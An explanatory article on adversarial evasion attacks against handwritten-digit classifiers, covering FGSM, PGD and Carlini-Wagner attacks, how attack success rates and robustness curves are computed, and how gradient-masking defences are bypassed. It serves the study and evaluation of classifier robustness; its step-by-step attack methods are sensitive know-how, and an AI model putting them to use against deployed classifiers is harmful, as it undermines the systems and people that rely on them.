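# Measuring adversarial attacks on digit classifiers across many images, and mapping the pixels that cause misclassification

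## What is an adversarial attack on a digit classifier?

An adversarial attack is a deliberate change, usually a small one, to the input of a trained classifier that makes it give the wrong answer. The attacker alters only the image, at the moment of use, so security researchers also call this an evasion attack. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" for such images in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They reduced a small neural network's accuracy on handwritten digits to 0% with alterations whose root-mean-square size was about 0.065 per pixel, on a scale where blank paper and full ink differ by 1. Random noise more than four times as large made the same network err on only 4.3% of images. The damage depends far more on the direction of the change than on its size, and an attacker with the right information can compute that direction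 with little computing power.

### The digits and the classifier

Most experiments of this kind use MNIST, a set of grey-scale handwritten digits that dates from around 1994. It holds 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each 28 by 28 pixels. Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, reconstructed how MNIST's creators made it. The creators took black-and-white scans of digits written by Census Bureau employees and high school students, shrank each digit to fit a 20 by 20 pixel box, and placed the box in the 28 by 28 frame so that the digit's centre of gravity was in the middle. The shrinking process smoothed the digits' edges, which produced the grey values.

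The order of the test images matters when an experiment attacks only some of them. According to Yadav and Bottou, the first 5,001 come from students and the other 4,999 come from 48 Census Bureau employees, whose writing is much cleaner and contributes little to the total error. An experiment on the first 1,000 test images therefore covers only students' handwriting.

A digit classifier takes the 784 pixel values of an image, usually scaled to run from 0 to 1, and computes ten raw scores, called logits, one per digit. The softmax function turns these into ten positive numbers that add up to 1, which serve as probabilities, and the classifier's answer is the digit with the highest probability. The network that computes the scores can be very small. Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026), in *Evasion Attacks*, used two convolutional layers (which slide small filters across the image), a pooling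 layer that shrinks the result, and a hidden layer of 128 units. After two passes through the training images, the network correctly classified 98.63% of unaltered test images, a measure called clean accuracy.

### The gradient with respect to the pixels

Training a network requires a loss, a single number that measures how wrong the network is on an image. The usual loss for digits is cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct digit. A probability of 0.99 gives a loss of about 0.01, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. During training, software computes how a slight change in each of the network's weights would affect the loss, then adjusts the weights to lower it.

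An attacker turns this procedure around. The weights stay fixed, and the software computes how the loss would respond to a slight change in each pixel. The result is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, a list of 784 numbers. Backpropagation, the algorithm that supplies the gradients for training, supplies this one as well. If the entry for some pixel is 0.5, raising that pixel by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.005. A negative entry means that the attacker should lower the pixel instead, and an entry near zero means that small changes there hardly matter. For a small perturbation δ, the change in the loss is approximately the sum over all pixels of gradient entry times pixel change:

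L(x + δ) − L(x) ≈ g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + g₇₈₄δ₇₈₄

Each term in this sum is positive if δᵢ has the same sign as gᵢ. There are 784 terms, so the sum can be large even if each term is small.

### What the attacker may change, know and aim for

Without a limit on δ the exercise would be trivial, because an attacker could simply replace a 3 with a 7. Experiments therefore set a perturbation budget, written ε, which caps the size of δ in a stated norm. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe the three in common use. The L0 norm counts the pixels that change. The L2 norm is the ordinary Euclidean length of the perturbation, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any one pixel, so a budget in L∞ lets the attacker alter every pixel at once provided that none moves by more than ε. The same perturbation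 can look large in one norm and small in another:

| Change to a 28 by 28 image | L0 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel goes from 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ten pixels each change by 0.5 | 10 | 1.58 | 0.5 |
| All 784 pixels each change by 0.1 | 784 | 2.8 | 0.1 |

A budget is thus meaningless without its norm, and Carlini and Wagner caution that none of the three norms matches human perception perfectly. Some budgets are also too large to test anything. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) that an attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any digit into a uniformly grey square, which no classifier could read.

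The altered image must also be valid, with every pixel between 0 and 1. Strictly, each pixel must also be one of the 256 grey levels that an image file can store. Rounding to those levels rarely affects an attack with changes of 0.1 per pixel, but Carlini and Wagner found that it can make attacks with much smaller changes fail, so they counted successes only after rounding.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's architecture and all its weights, and can compute the gradient directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks this access, but can query the classifier and observe its answers, or train a substitute network and attack that, hoping the same images fool the original. White-box attacks are the natural choice for measuring how vulnerable a classifier is, because an attacker who knows more can do at least as much harm.

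An untargeted attack aims for any wrong digit, while a targeted attack aims for a particular one, such as making the classifier read a 7 as a 1. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, also divide attacks into two families. A fixed-budget attack looks for an error within a given ε, while a minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest perturbation that causes an error. The choice affects how to count success over many images, because a fixed-budget attack gives a yes or no for each image and a minimum-norm attack gives a distance.

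### A worked example with four pixels

A classifier small enough to check by hand shows how the signs do their work. Suppose that an image has only four pixels and that the classifier decides between two digits. It multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and answers "7" if the score is positive and "3" if it is negative. Let the weights be w = (3, 1, −2, 0), the constant b = −0.9, and the image x = (0.8, 0.5, 0.4, 0.1). The score is

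3 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.4 + 0 × 0.1 − 0.9 = 1.2

and the answer is "7". An attacker who wants a "3" must bring the score down by 1.2, with a budget of 0.2 in the L∞ norm. The first two weights are positive, so those pixels should go down. The third weight is negative, so that pixel should go up. The fourth has no influence and can stay as it is. This gives δ = (−0.2, −0.2, +0.2, 0) and a new image (0.6, 0.3, 0.6, 0.1), all of whose values are valid. The new score is

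3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.3 − 2 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.1 − 0.9 = 0

which lies exactly on the boundary between the two answers. Any budget above 0.2 tips the image over to "3". No budget below 0.2 can do so, because the most that an L∞ perturbation can take off the score is ε times the sum of the absolute weights, here 6ε.

The first pixel contributes 0.6 to the fall in the score, the second 0.2 and the third 0.4, yet all three change by the same amount. An L∞ attack on a linear classifier changes every pixel that has any influence by the full amount allowed, so the perturbation shows the signs of the weights but not their sizes.

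An attack gets easier as the number of pixels grows. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, observed that the most an attacker can change the score is ε times the average absolute weight times the number of pixels. In the example this is 0.2 × 1.5 × 4 = 1.2. If an image had 784 pixels with the same average weight and the same starting score, a change of about 0.001 per pixel would be enough. This figure exaggerates the effect, because real classifiers do not keep their scores fixed as images grow, but many tiny changes in the right direction still add up to a large change in the score.

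### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow and colleagues turned this reasoning into an attack on networks of any kind, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It treats the network as if it were linear around the image in question, with the gradient in the role of the weights:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Here y is the correct digit, ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and the sign function replaces each entry with +1, −1 or 0. The attacker computes the gradient once, adds ε times its sign to each pixel, and clips the results to the range from 0 to 1. For a targeted attack, the attacker replaces y with the desired wrong digit and subtracts the step instead of adding it, to lower the loss for that digit.

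FGSM is exact for a linear classifier of two digits, as in the four-pixel example. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a classifier to tell 3s from 7s. Its error was 1.6% on unaltered images and 99% on images attacked with ε = 0.25. A deeper network that classified all ten digits had an error of 89.4% when attacked with the same ε. The researchers took these results as evidence that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions.

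Later measurements complicate that explanation. Carlini and Wagner moved in a straight line from each of 1,000 test images to its adversarial counterpart, and found that the target class's score changed almost linearly along the way, with a correlation above 0.9. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an image and its FGSM counterpart lie on different linear pieces of the network's function, and that the function bends more often in the FGSM direction than in a random one. The two findings are compatible, since a line with many slight bends can still be nearly straight overall. But because of these bends, the gradient an attacker computes at the starting image may point the wrong way for some pixels by the time the image has moved by ε.

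### Projected gradient descent

The remedy is to take many short steps and recompute the gradient at each one. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry and colleagues made the standard test, works as follows for an L∞ budget:

1. Start from a random point within ε of the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move each pixel by a small step α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
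4. Pull any pixel that is now more than ε from its original value back to that limit, and clip values outside the range from 0 to 1.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a set number of rounds.

In symbols, with Π for the pulling back in step 4, each round computes

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xᵗ, y)))

The word "descent" is a historical leftover. The attacker increases the loss, which is equivalent to descending its negative. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues used ε = 0.3 with 40 steps of size 0.01.

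Hummel and colleagues ran both attacks on the same small network, so their results show the benefit of PGD's extra steps. At ε = 0.02, accuracy was almost the same under both attacks, at 97.67% with FGSM and 97.58% with PGD. At ε = 0.15, it was 60.20% with FGSM and 32.47% with PGD. We would expect this if the linear approximation is good close to the image and gets worse further away. The gap at ε = 0.15 may understate PGD's advantage, because 20 steps of 0.01 could move a pixel by at most 0.2, while the allowed range was 0.3 wide.

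PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst possible perturbation within the budget, because the loss has many local maxima and PGD climbs to the nearest one. Mądry and colleagues examined how much this matters by restarting the attack from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of images. The maxima they found were far apart but had very similar loss values, with no extreme outliers. From this they conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better. They also conceded that there might be isolated higher maxima that their method could not find, so their evidence supports PGD as a strong attack but does not prove that it is the strongest.

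### Searching for the smallest perturbation

FGSM and PGD both start with a limit on the size of the perturbation. Szegedy and colleagues had earlier searched for the smallest perturbation, in the L2 norm, that makes the classifier output a chosen wrong digit while keeping every pixel valid. This is difficult because the classifier either outputs the chosen digit or doesn't, and that condition has no useful gradient.

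The Carlini-Wagner attack replaces that condition with a penalty f, which depends on how far the target digit's score is below the highest score among the other digits. The penalty is zero once the target's score matches that highest score. The attacker uses gradient descent to minimise the size of δ plus c times f. The constant c sets how much a successful attack counts relative to a small change, and the attacker searches for the smallest c that still produces the wrong digit.

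Carlini and Wagner built versions of their attack for all three norms. Their L0 version repeatedly freezes the pixels that matter least, whereas an earlier L0 method, the saliency-map attack JSMA, greedily adds pixels to the set it alters.

### Why researchers still use digits, and what limits them

Digits remain a common test bed partly because the images are small, a network trains quickly, and an attack can run over thousands of images with little computation. Anyone can also judge by eye whether an altered 7 still looks like a 7, which is much of the appeal for teaching. In one example from Hummel and colleagues, the network correctly classified a clean 7 with a confidence of 0.9986, but after an FGSM perturbation of 0.15, it classified the image as a 1 with a confidence of 0.7069.

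There was also a scientific reason to keep working on MNIST. *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (Schott, Rauber and colleagues, 2018) argued that the dataset was "far from being solved" for adversarial attacks, even though ordinary accuracy had long been close to perfect, and that every neural network at the time could be fooled by perturbations too small to make sense to a human observer.

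The main limitation of MNIST is that its images are nearly binary. According to *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), over 80% of the pixels in an average image are exactly 0 or 1, and only 6% lie between 0.2 and 0.8. A very simple defence against L∞ attacks is therefore to round every pixel to 0 or 1 before classifying. If an attacker can change each pixel by at most 0.3, a blank pixel can rise only to 0.3, which rounds back to 0. The attacker can flip only the pixels that start between 0.2 and 0.8, about 47 out of 784. An ordinary network with this rounding step was about as robust as the network that Mądry and colleagues had trained on attacked images. Rounding does not offer the same easy defence for colour photographs, and *Ensemble Adversarial Training* warns that results on MNIST do not always carry over to harder tasks.

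However, *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) shows that rounding can make two images identical even when people read them as different digits, so the classifier confidently gives both the same label. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) adds that such simple L∞ defences become a handicap when a network must withstand attacks in several norms at once, and concludes that MNIST should not be abandoned yet. These objections seem persuasive. They support using MNIST to study attacks in different norms, though a high score against L∞ attacks alone remains weak evidence about anything beyond digits.

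The digits are also easy to classify and uniformly placed. In Yadav and Bottou's experiments, a version of LeNet-5, a convolutional network design from the 1990s, misclassifies only about 0.8% of the test images. Because every digit is centered in its frame, a given pixel tends to have a similar role from one image to the next, and the outer border is nearly always blank. This makes it reasonable to add up perturbations pixel by pixel across a batch, which would make little sense for photographs in which the object can appear anywhere.

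## How is attack success counted over many images?

Researchers test a classifier by repeating an attack on hundreds or thousands of digits and reporting the results as a few percentages. These depend on which images the researchers count and how they treat failed attacks, so the same results can give success rates several percentage points apart.

### Running the batch

A batch evaluation usually goes as follows:

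1. Fix the classifier and the list of images. The weights stay frozen throughout, and the list records each image's position in the test set so that others can repeat the experiment.
2. Classify every unaltered image and record the answer.
3. Attack each image separately, with the same norm, budget and settings.
4. Measure the perturbation in the finished image. Confirm that it is within the budget and that every pixel lies between 0 and 1.
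5. Classify the finished image afresh.
6. Store a row for each image with the true digit, the clean prediction, the prediction after the attack, whether the attack succeeded, and the distance.

Steps 4 and 5 guard against programming errors. An attack may record a success partway through and then clip or round the image, which can undo the misclassification. A perturbation may also slightly exceed its budget, in which case it counts as a success only for a larger budget.

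In step 1, some researchers choose the whole test set, and others draw a sample. Zhang, Pal Chowdhury and Christakis (2019), in *DeepSearch*, drew 1,000 test images at random from those their classifier got right. Researchers should fix the list of images before the attack starts, because selectively dropping images afterwards can raise or lower the success rate.

### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and attack success rate

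Suppose that there are N images. Write f(x) for the classifier's answer on an image x, y for the correct digit, and x′ for the attacked image. The symbol 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false. Clean accuracy is then

Clean accuracy = (1/N) Σ 1[f(xᵢ) = yᵢ]

and the measured robust accuracy is

Robust accuracy = (1/N) Σ 1[f(xᵢ) = yᵢ and f(x′ᵢ) = yᵢ]

The attack success rate (ASR) has a different denominator. If M is the number of images that the classifier gets right before the attack, then

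ASR = (1/M) Σ 1[f(xᵢ) = yᵢ and f(x′ᵢ) ≠ yᵢ]

Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019) define the ASR of an untargeted attack this way in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) uses the same definition, which it limits to images that were initially classified correctly to separate the attack's effect from errors the classifier makes anyway.

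Other papers divide by all the images. Cinà and colleagues, for example, define attack success rate (ASR) as the number of misclassified images whose perturbation is within the budget, divided by the size of the dataset. An image that the classifier got wrong before the attack therefore counts as a success, since it needs no perturbation.

As an example, take a batch of 1,000 images of which the classifier gets 980 right when they are clean. An attack, A, fools the classifier on 790 of the 980. The results can appear in print in at least three ways:

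| What the researcher counts | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Newly fooled images, out of those first classified correctly | 790 / 980 | 80.6% |
| Newly fooled images, out of all images | 790 / 1,000 | 79.0% |
| All images wrong after the attack, out of all images | 810 / 1,000 | 81.0% |

Robust accuracy is 190 out of 1,000, or 19.0%. It equals clean accuracy times the share of correctly classified images that stay correct under attack, 0.98 × (1 − 0.806). It also equals 100% minus the last figure in the table.

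For an accurate digit classifier, the choice of denominator changes the success rate by only a point or two. It matters much more for a classifier with low clean accuracy. If a classifier gets only 800 of 1,000 images right and an attack fools it on 400 of those 800, the success rate is 50% of the correctly classified images, 40% of all images, or 60% if the 200 images it already got wrong also count as successes. Under the last convention, an attack that did nothing would have a success rate of 20%.

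Dividing by the initially correct images therefore seems the better way to describe an attack, but this rate can mislead readers about the classifier. A program that outputs "1" for every image classifies only about 11% of the MNIST test digits correctly, yet its ASR is 0% because no perturbation can change its output. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) recommend in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that every evaluation also report clean accuracy. Readers can then calculate robust accuracy from the two figures.

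The conversion is useful when researchers attack only images that the classifier gets right. Zhang and colleagues tested one network on SVHN, a set of digits cropped from photographs of house numbers. The network's clean accuracy was 93.70%, and their attack succeeded on 83.1% of the correctly classified images. Robust accuracy over all images was therefore about 0.937 × 0.169, or 15.8%, assuming their sample was typical.

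Some researchers also attack images that the classifier already gets wrong, and the perturbation can accidentally turn a wrong answer into a right one. If this happens to 5 of the 20 initial errors in the example, the classifier gets 195 attacked images right instead of 190. An ASR estimated only from the accuracies before and after the attack would then be (98.0 − 19.5) / 98.0, or 80.1%, slightly below the true 80.6%. The formula for robust accuracy above avoids this problem because it counts only images classified correctly both before and after the attack. This is the right requirement for a worst case, since an attacker can always leave an image unchanged.

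Papers also disagree about what makes an example adversarial. Carlini and colleagues note that many require the classifier to get the original image right, while some require only that its answer change. Under the looser rule, an attack that corrects a misread digit counts as a success.

### Counting targeted attacks

A targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier gives the digit that the attacker chose. Dong and colleagues divide by all N images in this case:

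Targeted ASR = (1/N) Σ 1[f(x′ᵢ) = tᵢ]

where tᵢ is the target for image i. If an attacker wants the classifier to read a 7 as a 1 and it reads a 9 instead, the attack has failed by this measure even though the classifier has made an error. Subtracting a targeted ASR from 100% therefore does not give robust accuracy.

The rate also depends on how the researcher picks the target. There are nine wrong digits for each image, and some are much easier to reach than others. Researchers commonly report one or more of the following:

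- For the average target, they pick one of the nine wrong digits at random for each image.
- For the easiest target, they attack towards all nine and keep the one that takes the smallest change.
- For the hardest target, they attack towards all nine and keep the one that takes the largest change.

The choice of target class can determine the attack success rate (ASR). Suppose the smallest L∞ changes that turn a 7 into each of the nine other digits are 0.10, 0.12, 0.14, 0.15, 0.16, 0.18, 0.20, 0.24 and 0.31. A budget of 0.15 is enough for four of the nine targets. Over a batch of images like this one, the ASR would be 100% with the easiest target, 0% with the hardest and about 44% with a target chosen at random.

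In papers, "best case" often means the easiest target and "worst case" the hardest. These terms are confusing because they describe the attacker's point of view. For the classifier, the worst case is an attacker who can choose the easiest target.

Nine targeted attacks, one for each wrong digit, sometimes find errors that a single untargeted attack misses. In principle, an untargeted attack is the same as a targeted attack on the easiest wrong digit, because the smallest change that causes any error must lead to one of those nine digits. But Carlini and colleagues explain that many untargeted attacks lower the classifier's confidence in the correct digit, while targeted attacks raise its confidence in another, so the searches can test different changes to the image. An error found by a targeted attack also counts as an untargeted success, even if the classifier outputs a wrong digit other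 than the target.

### Combining several attacks

Researchers usually run more than one attack, since an attack that fails on one image may still work on another. In the example, suppose that a different attack, B, uses the same norm and budget and fools the classifier on 700 of the 980 images. At least one of the two attacks succeeds on 850 images. The overlap looks like this:

| | B succeeds | B fails | Total |
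|---|---|---|---|
| A succeeds | 640 | 150 | 790 |
| A fails | 60 | 130 | 190 |
| Total | 700 | 280 | 980 |

The ASR is 80.6% for attack A and 71.4% for attack B, and their mean is 76.0%. If an image counts as a success when at least one attack fools the classifier, the rate is 850 / 980, or 86.7%. The classifier labels only 130 images correctly under both attacks, so its robust accuracy is 130 / 1,000, or 13.0%.

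The per-image figure is the one that bounds the classifier's robustness. An image is robust if no perturbation within the budget can cause an error, so a single successful perturbation proves that the image is not robust, even if other attacks on it fail. An image that withstands every attack tried may still not be robust, because a better attack might succeed. True robust accuracy on these images is therefore at most 13.0%, and it may well be lower.

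The mean, by contrast, is the success rate of an attacker who picks A or B at random, with equal probability, for each image. It falls whenever a researcher adds an attack with a below-average success rate. Adding a third attack that never succeeds would lower the mean from 76.0% to 50.7%, even though the classifier would be just as vulnerable. Adding an attack can never lower the per-image worst-case success rate.

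Reporting the best single attack, here A with 80.6%, is better than reporting the mean, but it can still greatly understate how often an attacker succeeds by choosing an attack for each image. Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, gives an extreme example with n images and n attacks, where each attack fools the classifier on only one image, a different one each time. The classifier's error rate under each attack is 1/n, which approaches zero as n grows, yet an attacker who picks the right attack for each image always succeeds. Goodfellow calls this per-image method attack bundling and argues that evaluations of defences should report its result, and give separate rates for each attack only where they help diagnose a problem.

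The method requires the per-image records from the batch, because the rates for A and B alone show only that the combined rate is between 80.6% and 100%.

The gain from bundling attacks is often modest. Carlini and colleagues recommend per-image reporting but acknowledge that the strongest single attack often comes very close to the per-image worst case. In a demonstration on MNIST with an L∞ budget of 0.3, Goodfellow combined a 40-step PGD attack, a 1,000-step PGD attack, and uniform random noise. The bundle was only slightly stronger than the 1,000-step attack alone. Running each attack with several random restarts made the bundle stronger still. Restarts are also a form of bundling, since each starting point amounts to a separate attack.

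This method assumes an attacker who can try every attack on an image and keep whichever works. Real attackers cannot always do this, because a service may ban an account that sends suspicious images, or the attacker may not see the image until moments before it has to be altered. Goodfellow accepts that the method assumes a patient attacker, but points out that someone with a copy of the classifier can test all the attacks in private and submit only the one that works. The assumption seems right for measuring worst-case robustness, but an estimate of the risk to a particular service might need to assume a more limited attacker.

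Bundling also works for classifiers that can decline to answer when unsure. An attack on such a classifier succeeds only if it causes a wrong answer with enough confidence to pass the classifier's confidence threshold. For each test image, *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (2019) therefore pools the adversarial images from all attacks and restarts and keeps the one with the highest confidence.

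All the attacks in a bundle must use the same limits. If A used an L∞ budget of 0.1 and B an L2 budget of 2, the combined figure would measure the success of an attacker who may use either kind of change, so it should not be compared with results for L∞ alone.

### Sampling error and variation between runs

The ASR of 80.6% comes from 980 images, and another 980 would have given a slightly different figure. If the images are a random sample, the usual approximate 95% interval for a proportion is

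ASR ± 1.96 × √(ASR × (1 − ASR) / M)

For attack A, the interval is 0.806 ± 1.96 × √(0.806 × 0.194 / 980), or about 80.6% ± 2.5 points (78.1% to 83.1%). The width shrinks with the square root of the number of images, so at the same success rate the margin would be about ±7.8 points with 98 images and ±0.8 points with 9,800.

The formula is unreliable when the success rate is close to 0% or 100%, as it often is for strong attacks on undefended classifiers. If an attack succeeded on 979 of 980 images, the formula would give an upper limit of 100.1%. If it succeeded on all 980, the interval would have no width, wrongly implying that there is no uncertainty. In that case, dividing 3 by the number of images gives a rough upper limit on the failure rate, here about 0.3%. Wilson's interval, which most statistical software includes, works across the whole range.

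The interval also assumes that the images represent the digits the researcher cares about. The first 1,000 MNIST test images, all in students' handwriting, are not a random sample of the test set, and no formula can correct for that. The interval around A's success rate also does not account for stronger attacks. Adding attack B raised the rate on the same images to 86.7%, well outside the interval of 78.1% to 83.1%.

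For two attacks run on the same images, counting the images where only one succeeds is a better comparison than checking whether their intervals overlap. In the example, A alone succeeds on 150 images and B alone on 60. The difference in ASR is 90 / 980, or 9.2 points, with a 95% interval of about 2.8 points either way. Treating the results as coming from separate samples would widen the margin to 3.8 points, because it ignores that many images are easy or hard for both attacks.

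Attack success also varies between runs. PGD starts from a random point, so a second run on the same classifier and images may succeed on a slightly different set. Suppose that five runs of attack A succeed on 786, 793, 790, 788 and 793 images. The mean is 790 and the standard deviation is about 3 images, or 0.3 percentage points. An error bar of 0.3 points correctly describes how repeatable the attack is, but it greatly understates the uncertainty about new digits. Retraining the classifier from different random weights would add another source of variation.

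The reporting checklist in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) addresses this confusion. According to the checklist, authors should state which source of variability an error bar captures and whether the bar shows a standard deviation or a standard error. They should also avoid symmetric error bars that extend into impossible values.

Repeated runs of an attack can serve two purposes. To describe how reliable the attack is, a researcher averages the success rates of the runs. To bound the classifier's robustness, the researcher pools the runs and counts an image as fooled if any of them succeeded. Pooling can make a large difference for borderline images. If an attack succeeds on an image from 20% of starting points, a single run will usually miss the error, but ten independent runs will find it with a probability of 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Carlini and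 colleagues report that earlier work found at least ten random starting points effective. Since the pooled rate rises with the number of restarts, a report should include both.

### Why an average distance can mislead

A minimum-norm attack gives a distance for each image it succeeds on, and the obvious way to summarize these distances is to take their mean. Researchers often leave out the images on which the attack finds no adversarial example. This favors an attack that fails on hard images, because those images need large perturbations that would have raised its mean.

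Five images are enough to show the effect. Suppose that a strong attack fools the classifier on all five, with L∞ distances of 0.05, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. A weak attack succeeds only on the first three, and needs larger changes on each of them:

| Image | Strong attack | Weak attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.2 | fails |
| 5 | 0.3 | fails |
| Mean over successes | 0.15 | 0.10 |

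The weak attack is worse on every image, but its mean is a third lower.

Something similar may have happened in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, who compared attacks that can only query the classifier. On an undefended SVHN network, the QL-NES attack had the lowest average L2 distortion of the five they tested, at 1.80% of the size of the original image, compared with 3.17% for their own attack. But QL-NES succeeded on only 62.4% of the images, while theirs succeeded on all of them. We can't tell from the averages alone how much of the difference comes from the missing images and how much from the attacks themselves. Both attacks were built for the L∞ norm, and in that norm QL-NES had the larger average distortion, 2.58% against 1.89%. Zhang and colleagues sensibly use average distortion to rank attacks only when the attacks have similar success rates.

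One fairer way to compare distances is to average over only the images on which both attacks succeed. In the five-image example, this gives 0.083 for the strong attack and 0.10 for the weak one, which ranks them correctly but ignores the hard images. Another way is to include the hard images by taking the median over all images and counting each failure as an infinite distance. This gives 0.1 for the strong attack and 0.12 for the weak one. If an attack fails on more than half of the images, its median is infinite, which makes the failure obvious.

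Carlini and colleagues recommend running an attack without a budget until it succeeds on every image, so that the mean or median distance covers all of them. Its success rate should always be 100%, so it is uninformative. To get a meaningful success rate, a researcher can set a limit on the distance, count everything beyond it as a failure, and state the limit.

How a program stores failures can also distort the mean. To compute accuracy within a budget ε, Dong and colleagues replace the result of a minimum-norm attack with the clean image whenever the perturbation exceeds ε. This is correct for accuracy, because the attack failed within the budget. But a program that then averaged distances over the returned images would count each failure as a distance of zero. In the example, this would lower the weak attack's mean from 0.10 to 0.06, making the attack look stronger.

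For a fixed-budget attack, the mean distance gives very little information. With FGSM, the L∞ distance is close to ε for almost every image, whether the image was easy or hard to attack.

### Building a robustness curve

A robustness curve shows successes and distances together. It plots robust accuracy against the perturbation budget. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, compute it from the distance d(x) that a minimum-norm attack finds for each image:

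Robust accuracy at ε = (1/N) Σ 1[d(xᵢ) > ε]

An image counts as robust at ε if the attack needed a perturbation larger than ε to cause an error. Images that the classifier gets wrong before any attack have a distance of zero, so the curve begins at clean accuracy. Images on which the attack fails have an infinite distance, so they count as robust at every ε.

For the strong attack's five distances, 0.05, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the curve follows from counting how many exceed each budget:

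| Budget ε | Distances greater than ε | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 of 5 | 100% |
| 0.05 | 4 of 5 | 80% |
| 0.1 | 2 of 5 | 40% |
| 0.2 | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| 0.3 | 0 of 5 | 0% |

At ε = 0.1, robust accuracy is 40%. The curve drops at each distance and stays flat in between, so it is still 40% at ε = 0.15. With thousands of images, the steps become too small to see. Two of the five distances are exactly 0.1, so counting only distances strictly smaller than the budget as successes would give 80% instead of 40%. Such ties are common in L∞ when a program rounds pixels to 256 grey levels.

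The weak attack would give 80% at ε = 0.1 and would never bring the curve below 40%, so the curves rank the two attacks correctly, whereas the means did not. The distance an attack finds may be larger than the smallest possible distance, so a measured curve lies on or above the true curve. To get as close as possible to the true curve, Scionis and colleagues take the smallest distance that any attack in their collection found for each image. This is the same per-image worst case as before, applied to every budget at once.

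Fixed-budget attacks such as PGD need more work, because each run tests only one value of ε. The simplest method is to repeat the whole batch at several values, such as ε = 0.05, 0.1 and 0.15. Dong and colleagues instead search for the smallest successful budget for each image by repeated halving. Starting from a range of 0 to 0.4, the search first runs PGD at 0.2. If that succeeds, it tries 0.1, and if 0.1 fails, it tries 0.15. Six attacks narrow the range to about 0.006. A perturbation found at a small budget is also valid at any larger one, so the researcher should keep it even if a later run at a larger budget fails.

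Comparing classifiers at a single budget can be misleading. Suppose a second classifier has distances of 0.12, 0.12, 0.12, 0.15 and 0.15 on the same five images. At ε = 0.1 its robust accuracy is 100%, compared with 40% for the first classifier. At ε = 0.15 its robust accuracy falls to 0%, while the first classifier's is still 40%. Which classifier looks more robust therefore depends on which budget a paper reports. Cinà and colleagues criticise single-budget success rates for this sensitivity to ε, and their AttackBench benchmark instead ranks attacks by areas under whole curves.

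Real classifiers do change rank when the budget changes. When Scionis and colleagues varied the budget for published defences on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, 17 defences moved by at least five places in the L2 ranking. On the larger photographs of ImageNet, all ten models moved by at least two places in the L∞ ranking. Most of these classifiers were trained to resist attack, and rankings of digit classifiers may be more or less stable.

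## When does a low success rate reflect a weak attack?

A low success rate alone is not enough to tell whether few images have an adversarial perturbation within the budget or the attack missed perturbations that exist. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) observe in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that one working attack is enough to defeat a defence, while a defender must show that no attack can succeed.

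A mathematical proof could establish that a classifier is robust, but Carlini and Wagner describe proofs as much harder to obtain in practice than attacks. Carlini and colleagues add that a proof covers only the images the researcher checks, and that the computation is often too slow even for modest-sized networks. Most evaluations therefore rely on attacks, and researchers have to judge whether a low success rate reflects a robust classifier or a weak attack.

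### How an attack misses a perturbation that exists

One cause is gradient masking, where the classifier's gradient doesn't help an attack find an error. Suppose the four-pixel classifier from the worked example, with weights (3, 1, −2, 0) and constant −0.9, now rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth before computing the score. The image (0.8, 0.5, 0.4, 0.1) already consists of tenths, so its score is still 1.2 and the answer is still "7". But a tiny change to any pixel disappears in the rounding, so every entry of the gradient is zero. FGSM takes the sign of zero, which is zero, and returns the image unchanged. It fails at every budget, even though a budget of 0.3 is more than enough to cause an error. For example, changing the image to (0.5, 0.2, 0.7, 0.1) stays within that budget and lowers the score to −0.6, which makes the answer "3".

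An attacker who knows about the rounding can ignore it when computing the gradient. The gradient then equals the weights, and FGSM works again. Athalye and colleagues call the general method Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation. The attacker runs the real classifier to get its output, but computes the gradient with a smooth approximation in place of the troublesome step.

Rounding is one of several ways a classifier can make its gradient unusable to an attacker. Some classifiers transform the image at random before classifying it, so the gradient changes from one computation to the next, and the attacker has to average it over many random draws. Others pass the image through so many successive computations that the gradient becomes extremely small or extremely large. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine learning conference, that claimed white-box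 robustness without a formal proof. Seven relied on making the gradient unusable in one of these ways. They defeated six of the seven completely and one partially.

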